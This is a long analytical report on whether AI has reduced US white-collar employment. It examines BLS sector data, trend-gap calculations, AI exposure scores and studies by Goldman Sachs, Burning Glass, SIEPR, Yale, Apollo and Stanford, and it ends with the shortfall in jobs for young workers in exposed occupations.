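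The annual growth figure also improved suspiciously fast. The BLS first reported a gain of 123,000 for the year to September 2026, then a gain of 269,000 for the year to October. October's hiring accounts for 70,000 of the difference and revisions to earlier months for 52,000. The remaining 24,000 arose because the starting point moved from September 2025 to October 2025, when the sector's employment was at its lowest. Even so, the 210,000 gain for the year to November is about twice the margin of error for a 12-month change. The claim that the sector is shrinking was accurate from mid-2023 to late 2025, but not afterwards.

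The information sector has not recovered in the same way. It has lost 381,000 jobs since November 2022, or 12%, and is now smaller than it was in February 2016. Telecommunications, film and broadcasting accounted for about 70,000 of the 119,000 jobs it lost in the past year. Publishing, which includes software publishers, lost 23,500. Data processing and web hosting lost 25,900, even though companies were spending record amounts on building data centres.

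The lasting decline in finance began later and is narrower. Employment dipped between August 2023 and April 2024, then recovered and peaked in May 2025, two and a half years after ChatGPT came out. Insurance carriers and related businesses account for 90,000 of the 99,000 jobs lost in the year to October 2026, while securities and investment firms added 29,000.

Job openings in a single sector vary too much from month to month to be a reliable early warning, although they should change before payrolls do. Haver Analytics reports that openings in professional and business services rose by 21.6% in September 2025 and fell by 7.6% in October, which left them 2.2% higher than a year earlier. These figures imply that openings in August 2025 were about 9% below their October 2024 level. An analyst could therefore have concluded that demand for office workers was falling in August and rising two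 months later. In December 2025 the sector's openings fell by 257,000, equal to two-thirds of the net national decline, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Openings in finance and insurance fell by 120,000 that month.

Hires are easier to interpret over a year. In the year to October 2026, hires must have exceeded departures by roughly 269,000 in professional and business services, while departures exceeded hires by about 218,000 in information and finance. National hiring changed little, from 5.3 million hires in January 2026 to 5.1 million in July, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

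### Goldman Sachs's industries below trend

In August 2026 Goldman Sachs published a study of AI and employment in several rich countries. Its economists found the clearest effects in a few industries, according to PYMNTS's *Goldman Finds Entry-Level Workers More Vulnerable to AI Displacement*. Employment in US call centres was 39% below trend, compared with 33% in Canada. US employment in software publishing, advertising and management consulting was also "sharply below trend".

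Employment in call centres is 39% below trend, but the industry is small. It is one part of business support services, which employs 622,000 people in total. If that whole group were 39% below trend, it would be short of about 400,000 jobs. The shortfall in call centres must be smaller, because the group also includes debt collectors, credit bureaus and other firms.

An industry can be below trend while still adding jobs. Employment in the BLS category that includes management consulting grew 2.5% in the past year, but if it had previously grown faster than that, it would have fallen further below trend. In call centres and software publishing, however, being below trend has largely meant job cuts.

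Goldman's economists also found that job openings had grown more slowly since the second half of 2022 in industries more exposed to AI automation. That starting date makes it harder to attribute the difference to AI, because interest rates were already rising and technology companies were starting to cut back before ChatGPT's release.

The bank described the effects as "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers", as quoted in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026). In a memo from late October 2026, Goldman described the effects as spreading to finance, telecoms and administrative services. The BLS figures partly support this. Insurers, telecoms companies and business support firms all cut jobs over the year, but administrative and support services as a whole gained 125,000.

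In Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market*, the economist Joseph Briggs points out that the technology industry's share of all US jobs has dropped below its long-term trend. Comparing shares has an advantage over comparing job totals, because a slowdown that affects every industry equally leaves the shares unchanged.

### The Burning Glass estimate of 1.5 million missing jobs

The largest recent claim about office work comes from *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 study by the Burning Glass Institute, which researches the labour market, and RAISE US, which former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports the study's main figures. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, and would have 33.4 million if employment had stayed on its 2005–19 path. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000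 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

BLS data show almost exactly the same two changes. From April 2023 to August 2026, professional and business services, information and finance lost 696,000 jobs, while all other industries gained 4.39 million. The employment level is harder to match. The three sectors had 34.4 million jobs in August, or about 31.9 million without temp agencies, so the researchers may have left temps out of their trend line.

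The contrast between falling office employment and growing employment elsewhere is weaker evidence of AI job losses than it appears. Private education and health services added 2.9 million jobs over the period, about two-thirds of the gain outside the office sectors, and most of that growth would have happened with or without AI. Combined employment in the three office sectors also peaked in April 2023, so any comparison that starts there shows the largest possible fall. Since February 2020, just before the pandemic, employment in those sectors has risen by 1.2 million.

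The decline has also paused. Combined employment in the three sectors rose by 51,000 in the year to October 2026, and unadjusted employment in November was only 3,000 higher than a year earlier. The recovery in professional and business services has offset the losses in the other two.

The study argues that the missing workers were never hired, rather than laid off, and cites a smaller share of entry-level postings in industries that use AI widely. The trend gap cannot show whether this is right, because unfilled vacancies and dismissals affect it in the same way. The study also cautions that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may account for some of the gap.

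AI would have to be removing jobs much faster than Goldman's economists estimate to explain the full 1.5 million. At 20,000 jobs a month, the top of the bank's range, AI would have removed 840,000 jobs in the 42 months from April 2023 to October 2026, little more than half the total. This calculation uses that rate even for the early months, when few firms used AI.

### How a trend gap changes with the base period

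To calculate a trend gap, an analyst picks a base period, measures how fast employment grew in it, and extends that growth to the present:

*trend gap = actual jobs − (jobs at the end of the base period + average monthly gain in the base period × months since)*

The three office sectors had 31.04 million jobs in February 2016 and 33.27 million in February 2020, an average gain of 46,300 a month. Another 80 months at that pace would have brought them to 36.97 million by October 2026. They had 34.42 million, about 2.5 million fewer. Researchers often use the same approach but fit a line through every month of the base period instead of joining its two ends.

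Other choices, applied to the same BLS data, give very different answers:

| How the trend is drawn | Expected jobs, October 2026 | Trend gap |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, February 2016 to February 2020 | 37.0 million | −2.5 million |
| Same period, with growth continuing to slow | 35.8 million | −1.4 million |
| Straight line, February 2016 to February 2021 | 34.1 million | +0.3 million |
| Straight line, February 2021 to November 2022 | 40.8 million | −6.4 million |
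| Share of all US jobs keeps to its 2016–20 trend | 35.3 million | −0.9 million |
| Share of all US jobs stays at its February 2020 level | 34.8 million | −0.4 million |

Neither extreme is credible, because the line that ends in February 2021 treats the pandemic recession as normal and the line that starts there treats the recovery as normal. They show why a base period should cover both good and bad years. The Burning Glass base period, 2005 to 2019, includes the recession of 2008–09. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports a shortfall of 2.3 million office jobs in February 2026, measured against hiring patterns from 2010 to 2019. Those years ran from the bottom of that recession through a long expansion, so they produce a steeper line and a bigger gap. The Burning Glass estimate came nine months later and is smaller, even though this kind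 of gap normally widens with time.

The gap between actual employment and the trend widens because the trend keeps rising. At 46,300 jobs a month, expected employment rises by about 556,000 a year. If office employment stayed flat, the gap would grow by that amount every year, and journalists could report another half a million missing jobs even though employment had not fallen.

The second row of the table accounts for a slowdown that had already begun. The three sectors added 604,000 jobs in the year to February 2017, then 561,000, 551,000 and 507,000 in the following three years. If annual growth had kept slowing at that rate, office employment would have reached only 35.8 million. More than a million of the missing jobs therefore depend on assuming that growth would have stopped slowing.

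The share-based rows are probably the best guide to changes specific to office work. National payroll growth has been weak since 2025, partly because immigration fell, and a straight-line projection from the 2010s doesn't account for that. But if AI also reduced total employment, the share-based rows would understate the gap, because they calculate the expected number of office jobs from that reduced total.

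None of these gaps measures AI's net effect on employment. If a laid-off copywriter becomes a teacher, the gap for office industries widens but national employment stays the same.

### Rival explanations for the shortfall

Companies hired heavily during the pandemic in 2021 and 2022, when borrowing was cheap and business had moved online, and many later decided they had hired too many people. Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026) lists this over-hiring as one likely reason that office sectors, which gained 49,000 jobs a month in the decade to April 2023, lost 19,000 a month afterwards. The other reasons it gives are streamlined work processes and cost-cutting in anticipation of savings from AI.

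How much of the decline over-hiring explains again depends on the trend used. Against the straight line from 2016 to 2020, the three sectors never had more than about 260,000 excess jobs, and losing those would only have brought them back to the line. Based on their expected share of all jobs, they had 1.1 million too many in November 2022 and have 0.9 million too few now, so the end of over-hiring accounts for more than half of the 2.0 million swing. The true effect is probably between these two estimates. Office work made up an unusually large share of employment in 2022 partly because hotels, restaurants and other leisure businesses still had 700,000 fewer jobs than before the pandemic, which inflates the second estimate.

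The timing supports over-hiring as the main cause of the early losses. Between April 2023 and July 2024, when well under 10% of firms used AI, the three sectors lost 405,000 jobs, nearly 60% of their total decline to October 2025. Employment then stopped falling during a year in which AI use spread to a quarter of firms. If AI were the main cause, losses should have grown with adoption, unless a few large technology companies adopted it early and made most of the cuts.

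The information sector is the exception. Its employment had fallen back to its February 2020 level by August 2024, and it has lost another 175,000 jobs since. Over-hiring during the pandemic cannot easily explain those later losses.

Higher interest rates discourage companies from starting projects and from buying the consulting, advertising and software that go with them. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) lists high rates and inflation among the pressures on employers at the end of 2026. Specialist housing contractors, which depend on mortgage rates and use little AI, lost 36,000 jobs in the year to October 2026, so high rates were still hurting employment where AI was not a plausible cause.

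The interest-rate explanation fits professional and business services quite well. Employment there reached a low in October 2025, just after the Fed cut rates in September, and then recovered, while employment in information and finance did not. Insurers earn more on their bonds when rates are high, so high rates are an unconvincing explanation for the 90,000 jobs lost in insurance.

Offshoring is hard to detect in American payroll data. If an insurer moves claims processing to Manila, the payroll survey records the lost American jobs but not the ones that replace them. Computer systems design and business support are the obvious candidates for offshoring, since companies have sent programming and call-centre work abroad for decades. They are also the industries where AI is most likely to replace people, so their losses of 25,600 and 21,300 jobs over the past year are consistent with either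 cause.

Some of the raw job losses come from declines that began before ChatGPT. Telecoms companies have been cutting staff for more than two decades, and they accounted for 35,000 of the information sector's 119,000 lost jobs in the past year. Such declines have less effect on a trend gap calculated industry by industry, because a steady earlier decline is already part of the trend. Without AI, a decline would have to accelerate to produce a gap.

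Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse—for now* presents broader evidence from the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre. In the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, the mix of occupations in the economy changed slightly faster than it had after the arrival of computers and the internet, but the faster change began before the release. According to All4Ed (2026), Cleveland Fed economists likewise traced the narrowing unemployment gap between young college and high-school graduates to a decades-long fall in the rate at which college graduates find jobs. The Yale analysis stops in 2025, so it cannot rule out a larger effect from AI systems that companies adopted in 2026.

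### Evidence that could separate the causes

Records from individual firms would show whether over-hiring or AI caused the losses better than any sector total. If over-hiring caused them, the companies that expanded fastest in 2021 and 2022 should have made the deepest cuts, whether or not they used AI. If AI caused them, employment at two firms with similar hiring histories should diverge after one adopts it. Researchers would then have to check employment across the whole industry, because the adopter may only have taken customers from its competitors.

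Output data also help distinguish AI from other causes of job losses. If high interest rates reduce demand for consulting, consultancies sell less and employ fewer people, whereas if AI takes over part of the work, they can sell as much as before with fewer staff. Moving work to India could have the same effect on sales and American staffing, so a rise in output per American worker is not enough to show that AI is the cause. Economists would also need to know whether imports of business services had risen and whether American companies had added staff abroad.

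Later data will also help test some of the explanations. Companies can reverse the hiring of 2021 and 2022 only once, so further cuts at firms already smaller than they were in 2019 would need another cause. If interest rates drove the earlier decline in professional and business services, the sector should weaken again, along with housing, after the Fed's rate rise in September 2026. If programmers and call-centre staff keep losing jobs whichever way rates move, AI and offshoring become the more likely causes.

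Even with complete records, researchers could not attribute some American job losses to AI or offshoring alone, because the two caused them together. For example, a company may move its help desk abroad because AI translation lets it hire people who speak little English.

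## Comparing occupations more and less exposed to AI

Since 2022, unemployment in the United States has risen about as much among the workers least exposed to AI as among the most exposed. Findings on employment and pay are more mixed. Some studies find that exposed occupations have fallen slightly behind, while others find that they have pulled ahead. Sorting workers by occupation avoids one problem with industry figures, which count a hospital's programmers as health care workers. But the results depend on how researchers score exposure, and they show only how one group has done relative to another, so AI's effect on total employment could be quite different.

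### How researchers score exposure

Most exposure scores start from O*NET, a Labor Department database that lists the tasks in each of about 800 occupations. Theoretical scores estimate how much of that work AI could do. In one widely used version, Tyna Eloundou and colleagues give a task a score of 1 if a large language model (LLM), the type of AI behind ChatGPT, could at least double the speed at which it is done. A task scores 0.5 if that speedup would require extra software built on the model, and 0 otherwise. An older score by Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans links ten uses of AI to the abilities each occupation requires.

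Other scores use records of what people do with AI. In March 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a measure it calls observed exposure. A task counts only if an LLM could in theory speed it up and usage records show enough people using Claude for it at work. Full automation of a task gets full weight, and use that helps a person do it gets half. The researchers then average the tasks, weighting each by the working time it takes.

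An invented insurance clerk shows how the two methods differ:

| Task | Share of time | Theoretical rating | Use found in the records | Observed rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting letters | 40% | 1 | Helps a person | 0.5 |
| Entering data from forms | 20% | 1 | Automated | 1 |
| Discussing claims by phone | 30% | 0.5 | None | 0 |
| Inspecting damaged property | 10% | 0 | None | 0 |
| Weighted average | | 0.75 | | 0.40 |

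People often use AI for fewer tasks than it could theoretically help with. In computer and mathematical occupations, Anthropic's researchers put theoretical exposure at 94% of tasks and observed coverage at 33%. Some of the difference comes from legal limits, missing software or the need for a person to check the result. For example, Eloundou and colleagues rate authorising drug refills as fully exposed, but Anthropic has never observed Claude doing it.

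Scores based on actual use also differ from each other. Edlich and Slok (2026), of the investment firm Apollo Global Management, compare five measures in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*. The three theoretical scores have correlations of 0.78 to 0.87 with one another, where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation between the Claude score and one built from Microsoft Copilot records is only 0.55, so either one explains about 30% of the variation in the other. The Copilot score correlates more strongly with each of the three theoretical scores than with the Claude score.

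People choose different AI products for different work, which probably explains part of this. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* notes that coding dominates Claude conversations, partly because Claude has a reputation for being good at it. Usage records also show the task more clearly than the job it belongs to. If an accountant asks a chatbot to tidy a client report, the record may look like editing. Edlich and Slok cite survey research by Alexander Bick and colleagues, who found that chat records overstate such generic activities compared with what workers report.

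Some scores look odd. Computer programmers have a Claude score of 0.75, but software developers, who do much of the same work, have 0.29. Writers and authors score 0.25, well below the 0.63 for wholesale sales representatives. A study with an exposure threshold of 0.5 therefore puts software developers and writers in the comparison group.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026) combines three theoretical scores and two based on AI use, and sorts occupations into four groups, from low to very high exposure. The groups are relative, so an occupation can rank as highly exposed even if AI does little of its work. The agency warns that the theoretical scores assume AI abilities from mid-2023 or earlier, and that most of the sources leave out image and video generation. None of the five scores accounts for bottlenecks, such as a task that a person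 must still do before the rest of the work can go ahead.

Errors in the exposure scores usually make a real effect look smaller. Suppose AI has lowered employment by 1% in exposed occupations and has not changed it elsewhere. If a fifth of the workers in each group belong in the other, measured employment falls by 0.8% in the exposed group and 0.2% in the comparison group. The measured gap is then 0.6 percentage points instead of 1.

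### Unemployment among more and less exposed workers

With two groups and two dates, a difference-in-differences calculation is a subtraction:

*relative effect = (exposed group after − exposed group before) − (comparison group after − comparison group before)*

The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) has published suitable figures from the household survey. According to SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs*, from July 2026, the unemployment rate had risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth:

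*0.77 − 0.85 = −0.08 percentage points*

Unemployment therefore rose slightly less among the workers most exposed to AI. A fifth of the labour force is about 34 million people, so the difference amounts to about 27,000 people, far too few for a survey of 60,000 households to measure reliably. The sensible reading is that unemployment rose about equally in both groups.

SIEPR's broad result does not seem to depend on its use of the Felten score. Anthropic's researchers applied their own score to the same survey and compared the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30% whose tasks hardly appear in Claude's records, such as cooks, bartenders and motorcycle mechanics. Unemployment rose slightly more in the exposed group after ChatGPT's release, but the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

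The Anthropic study estimates that it could detect an extra rise in unemployment of around 1 percentage point in the exposed group, so a smaller effect could escape notice. Because that group is a quarter of the labour force, one point is about 430,000 people, more than Goldman's highest estimate of AI's drag would produce in a year and a half. The comparison is much better at ruling out a severe shock. If a white-collar recession had doubled the exposed group's unemployment from 3% to 6%, about 1.3 million more people would have been looking for work, and the gap with less exposed workers should have been obvious.

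Either gap can be read as an effect of AI only by assuming that, without AI, unemployment would have changed equally in both groups. Economists call this the parallel-trends assumption, and it is a strong one here because the groups are so different. In Anthropic's data for late 2022, the exposed workers earned 47% more on average, and 17.4% of them had a graduate degree, compared with 4.5% of the unexposed. Unemployment also rose much more during the pandemic in the unexposed group, which has more in-person jobs.

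Other shocks since 2022 could bias the result in either direction. Iscenko and Millet (2026) find that vacancies in the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT came out. If the slump that followed raised unemployment among office workers, a simple before-and-after comparison would wrongly attribute some of that rise to AI. But high interest rates also hurt housebuilding, and tariffs hurt some factories, and both employ workers with little exposure to AI. If those pressures account for 0.3 points of the 0.85-point rise in unemployment among the least exposed workers, the rise without them would be 0.55 points. The 0.77-point rise in the exposed group would then be 0.22 points larger, equal to about 75,000 more unemployed people.

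Unemployment by occupation also leaves out or misclassifies some people AI might affect. The household survey classifies unemployed people by their last job, so a new graduate who has never worked has no occupation. An analyst who loses an office job, waits tables for a month and is then laid off again counts as an unemployed waiter, which puts them in the less exposed comparison group.

Employment and vacancy data avoid some of these gaps. SIEPR summarises two March 2026 studies by Federal Reserve economists. Leland Crane and Paul Soto found that employment in coding-heavy occupations was still growing, though more slowly than before. Jessica Liu and Douglas Webber found no evidence that adopting AI had reduced firms' job postings. The slowdown could still mean that there are fewer coding jobs than there would have been without AI.

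### How fast the mix of occupations is changing

The Budget Lab at Yale uses a broader test. If AI were removing large numbers of jobs in some occupations, and people were moving to others, the mix of occupations should be changing unusually fast. Yale's researchers measure this with a dissimilarity index, which compares each occupation's share of employment at two dates:

*index = ½ × the sum of the changes in all occupations' shares, ignoring plus and minus signs*

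In an economy with only three occupations, the calculation might look like this:

| Occupation | Share at the start | Share now | Change, ignoring sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 30% | 27% | 3 points |
| Nurses | 30% | 34% | 4 points |
| Drivers | 40% | 39% | 1 point |

The changes add up to 8 percentage points. The index is half that, 4, because each move appears twice, as a smaller share for one occupation and a larger share for another. An index of 4 means that 4% of workers would have to change occupation to restore the original mix.

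The index in this example would be 4 whether the mix changed because software replaced clerks or because an ageing population needed more nurses. The index also doesn't measure the total number of jobs. If clerks, nurses and drivers each lost a tenth of their jobs, their shares would stay the same and the index would be zero.

Yale's October 2025 study used this index to find that the occupational mix was changing slightly faster, a trend that began before ChatGPT's release. According to a summary of the study by Stan Ventures, a marketing company, the mix shifted by about 7 percentage points in the six years from 1996, when the internet was spreading, and the recent change was running about one point higher. One point is about 1.6 million workers.

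Two other checks in the study address job losses more directly. Brookings reports that the shares of workers in occupations with high, medium and low exposure to AI had stayed steady, and that unemployed people were not increasingly coming from exposed occupations. If AI had pushed large numbers of people out of exposed work, at least one of these measures would probably have changed.

Yale's later updates reached similar conclusions. Fortune (2026) quotes one from early 2026 as finding "stability, not major disruption at an economy-wide level". EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* reports that the update of 14 October 2026 still found no clear link between AI use and employment, although AI use had spread considerably by then.

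The index would probably not detect an effect as small as the ones Goldman estimates. If AI led 500,000 people to move from clerical work to other occupations, the index would rise by only about 0.3 points. Random errors in the household survey make such a change even harder to identify. The formula ignores whether an occupation's share rose or fell, so errors in different occupations add up instead of cancelling out.

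Friedman, who writes a newsletter, objects that job categories can't show how the work within a job changes. An accountant who now spends half the day checking AI output is still an accountant in the data. This is a fair criticism of anyone who uses the index to claim that AI hasn't changed work. It matters less for counting jobs, because the accountant is still employed.

### Slower growth in exposed occupations

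An August 2026 Goldman Sachs study of more than 800 occupations does find slower headcount growth in those more exposed to AI. City AM's *Goldman* reports that 10% more exposure is associated with 0.1 percentage points less growth a year in the United States, and more than 0.2 points less for entry-level workers.

Even a large difference in exposure therefore implies only slightly slower growth. For example, two occupations might start with 100,000 jobs each, with one 40 percentage points more exposed to AI than the other. If the less exposed occupation grows by 1.5% a year, Goldman's estimate implies that the more exposed one grows by 1.1%. Both add jobs, but after four years the more exposed occupation has about 1,700 fewer jobs than the other.

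A difference of that size would be hard to find in the unemployment figures, so Goldman's result doesn't contradict those of SIEPR and Yale. But it is an average association, and exposed occupations differ from others in more than their use of AI. Interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom could again explain part of the slower growth.

### The Apollo study of wages and employment

Edlich and Slok look for effects on pay as well as jobs. They use official data on 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and estimate the same equation for each outcome:

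*log(outcome) = occupation effect + year effect + β × exposure × after 2022 + error*

The occupation effect accounts for permanent differences between occupations, such as programmers earning more than typists. The year effect removes changes that were equal across all occupations. *β* then measures the relative change in exposed occupations from 2023 on.

The authors report that real wages grew 6.7 percentage points less in highly exposed occupations, and they found no significant effect on employment. They conclude that companies are using AI to hold down pay instead of cutting staff. Only 11 of the 321 occupations reach their threshold for high exposure, a Claude score of 0.5. Together these employ 5.8 million people, nearly half of them in customer service. Changes from 2022 to 2024 varied widely among the 11:

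| Occupation | Claude score | Employment | Real wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 0.75 | −17.2% | −6.1% |
| Customer service representatives | 0.70 | −5.3% | +2.6% |
| Data entry keyers | 0.67 | −14.0% | +3.2% |
| Medical records specialists | 0.67 | +0.1% | +2.1% |
| Market research analysts | 0.65 | +7.8% | +2.1% |
| Medical transcriptionists | 0.64 | −11.5% | −1.5% |
| Wholesale sales representatives | 0.63 | −0.5% | −1.3% |
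| Database architects | 0.58 | +3.7% | −2.7% |
| Financial analysts | 0.57 | +16.9% | −0.2% |
| Software testers | 0.52 | +1.7% | −2.9% |
| Statistical assistants | 0.51 | −12.1% | −5.4% |

These figures make the wage result look doubtful. Real wages in the 11 occupations fell by an average of 0.9% between 2022 and 2024, while the average for all 321 rose by 0.4%. The gap of 1.3 percentage points is about a fifth of the headline effect of 6.7 points. Most of that effect must therefore come from 2025 or from changes before 2022, since the equation compares the average for 2023–25 with the average for 2015–22. Fast wage growth among low-paid workers during the pandemic could produce such a gap even if AI had no effect.

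The result also changes sharply with the threshold. If high exposure starts at a score of 0.4, the wage effect is −1.9%. At 0.6 it is −1.7% and no longer statistically significant. Edlich and Slok describe their main estimate as lying between these two, but it is more than three times as large as either. If AI is the cause, a stricter threshold should give a larger effect, because it selects the occupations where people use AI most.

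The explanation may be that the main equation uses the score itself rather than a yes-or-no threshold. The paper reports an estimate for blue-collar occupations, which a yes-or-no measure could not produce because none of the 11 highly exposed occupations is blue-collar. If the main result also uses the score, 6.7% is the difference between an occupation with a score of 0 and one with a score of 1. The 11 occupations average 0.63 and the rest 0.15, so the implied gap between the two groups would be only about 3%.

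The employment finding is weak evidence that employment was stable. The estimate is −0.064, almost the same size as the one for wages, but its standard error is 0.087. Under the paper's interpretation, employment in the exposed occupations was about 6% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. The 95% confidence interval runs from 21% lower to 11% higher, and the 0.6 threshold gives a similar range. Applied equally to all 5.8 million workers, that means anything from 1.5 million fewer jobs to 600,000 more. The data are too imprecise to detect even quite large job cuts, so they cannot show that companies held down pay instead of cutting jobs.

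### Studies that find relative gains

Other researchers find that exposed workers have done better than average. Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025) report in *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* that earnings rose in highly exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release, the opposite of the Apollo result. They use synthetic difference-in-differences, which gives more weight to comparison occupations whose earlier trends resemble those of the exposed group. This makes the parallel-trends assumption more plausible, but it cannot correct for a shock that arrived at the same time as AI.

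*Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) cites another American study that compares industries within states and finds that employment and wages rose faster where exposure to LLMs was higher. *Labor, Despite AI*, by Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues, also finds that exposed workers gain on average relative to unexposed ones, particularly in occupations where firms do their own AI research and development instead of buying a finished product. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) draws on Danish records of who actually uses chatbots and finds effects on earnings and hours very close to zero.

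Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* attributes part of this disagreement to how researchers calculate exposure and whether they study firms or workers. Changes in who holds the jobs can also distort wage results. For example, an occupation with 80 senior staff on $100,000 and 20 juniors on $50,000 has average pay of $90,000. If employers stop replacing juniors and only 10 remain, the average rises by nearly 5%, to about $94,400, although nobody got a raise and 10 jobs disappeared.

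Results also depend on which outcome is measured. A fall in hiring can leave the unemployment rate of experienced workers unchanged, which is one reason studies of workers in their early twenties report larger effects than studies of everyone in an occupation.

### Why a relative effect is not a total

Even if exposure scores were perfect and employment in the two groups would have followed parallel trends without AI, comparing them would not show AI's total effect on employment. AI can also change employment in the less exposed occupations, for example by creating work for the electricians who wire data centres.

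With two groups, the total effect is:

*total effect = all jobs × effect on the comparison group + exposed jobs × gap*

The effects are percentages, and the gap is the effect on exposed jobs minus the effect on comparison jobs. Suppose there are 40 million exposed jobs and 120 million others, and a flawless study finds that AI has lowered employment in the exposed group by 1 percentage point relative to the rest. All of these outcomes fit that finding:

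| AI's effect on exposed jobs | AI's effect on other jobs | Gap | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.25% (−500,000) | −0.25% (−300,000) | −1 point | −800,000 |
| −1.00% (−400,000) | 0 | −1 point | −400,000 |
| −0.75% (−300,000) | +0.25% (+300,000) | −1 point | 0 |
| −0.50% (−200,000) | +0.50% (+600,000) | −1 point | +400,000 |

Because the comparison group is three times as large, a gain of only 0.25% there would cancel the loss. The 319,000 extra data-centre construction jobs that Goldman estimates equal 0.27% of the 120 million. They would cancel the loss only if AI investment created all of them and none of the builders came from other jobs in the comparison group, which is unlikely. But the two percentages are close enough that it isn't safe to ignore job gains in the comparison group.

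The error can also make losses look too large when displaced workers find new jobs. If 100,000 people leave exposed occupations and all of them find work in the comparison group, total employment stays the same. Employment falls by 0.25% in the exposed occupations and rises by 0.08% in the comparison group, a gap of 0.33 percentage points. Multiplying that gap by the 40 million exposed jobs would give an estimated loss of 133,000 jobs.

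The same problem affects Goldman's result for 800 occupations. Suppose the average job has 25% exposure. On Goldman's figures, employment at that level of exposure grows by 0.25 percentage points a year less than employment in occupations with no exposure. Multiplying by 160 million jobs gives an annual loss of 400,000. This estimate holds only if AI has no effect on employment in unexposed occupations. If AI investment and consumer spending raised employment by 0.25% in every occupation, the relationship between exposure and growth would be the same, but the net loss would be zero.

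The near-zero gap in the SIEPR figures means that AI has probably not shifted unemployment much from one group to the other, but it does not show how much of the rise in both groups, roughly 0.8 percentage points, AI caused. Anthropic's researchers acknowledge this limit and say they would not attribute a parallel rise in everyone's unemployment to AI. The year effect in the Apollo equation removes any such shared change, along with the effects of interest rates and anything else that affected all occupations equally.

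Economists can fill in the missing part only with other evidence or a model of the whole economy. Chequer and colleagues use their relative estimates to set up a model in which firms automate tasks and workers can retrain, then study how employment might change as AI improves. The total such a model produces depends partly on its assumptions, such as how easily a displaced clerk can learn another job.

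## Measuring the gap among young workers, and what it adds to the total

The evidence that AI has reduced employment is strongest for workers in their early twenties. In payroll records up to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of the same age group in less exposed occupations. National surveys show a much smaller gap, and economists disagree about how much of the gap AI caused. It probably amounts to a few hundred thousand jobs at most, out of nearly 160 million, and many of the young people who missed out on those jobs found other work.

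### The 19% shortfall in payroll records

The 19% figure comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen), the August 2026 revision of a Stanford study from a year earlier. Its data cover 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month at firms that used the payroll company ADP throughout the period from January 2021 to June 2026. The study sorts occupations into five groups by theoretical AI exposure and tracks employment in each group by age.

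Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three:

*shortfall = 1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) = 19%*

Almost half of the gap therefore comes from employment growth in less exposed occupations, and the rest from a fall in exposed ones. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%. Across all ages, employment rose by 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 6% in the whole sample, and the researchers find no sign of economy-wide displacement.

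The November 2025 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine* reported a relative decline of 16%, adjusted for events that affect a whole firm. The revision's headline figure of 19% is a simple comparison of growth rates, so the two figures are not directly comparable. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the revision, uses the simple measure throughout and reports that the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026.

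The firm-adjusted result has become less secure. The method compares exposed and less exposed young workers at the same company, so a general hiring freeze there cannot create a gap. In August 2025, the estimate was a relative decline of about 11% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. With newer data, better occupation codes and the same rules for including firms, Brynjolfsson and colleagues now get about 5%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The estimate for the second most exposed fifth held up at about 12%, but the most exposed group should show the larger decline if AI were the only cause.

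### Hiring fell, but departures did not rise

In the ADP records, both hiring and departures have slowed since 2022. Among young people, departures slowed at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed, so layoffs cannot explain the gap. The gap opened because hiring of young people slowed more in exposed occupations.

Atkinson and Yamco, two economists at the Dallas Fed, found the same pattern in the household survey. Their paper, *Young workers' employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, reports no increase in the number of exposed young workers moving from a job into unemployment. The main change was that fewer people went straight into an exposed job from outside the labour force, for example from college.

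Government records also suggest that young workers' employment fell because of reduced hiring. *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, uses data that match employees to their employers and compares industries within each state. In the most exposed fifth of these industry-state groups, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. The paper's abstract gives fewer hires as the main cause. Hiring had largely recovered by early 2025, but from a smaller base of jobs.

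A general hiring slump could cause part of this gap without AI. Many exposed jobs require a degree, so people enter them at 22 or later. A hiring freeze hits recent graduates hardest because most older workers already have jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond that the gap also appears in occupations that don't require a degree and among 18- to 21-year-olds, although their sample of workers that young is small.

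The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026) examines five influences on young people's employment between April 2023 and December 2025, including immigration and factory jobs. It attributes the largest share of the deterioration to the drop in job openings across the economy, and a smaller but meaningful share to demand for AI-related jobs, especially among new graduates.

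### Interest rates, remote work and technology firms

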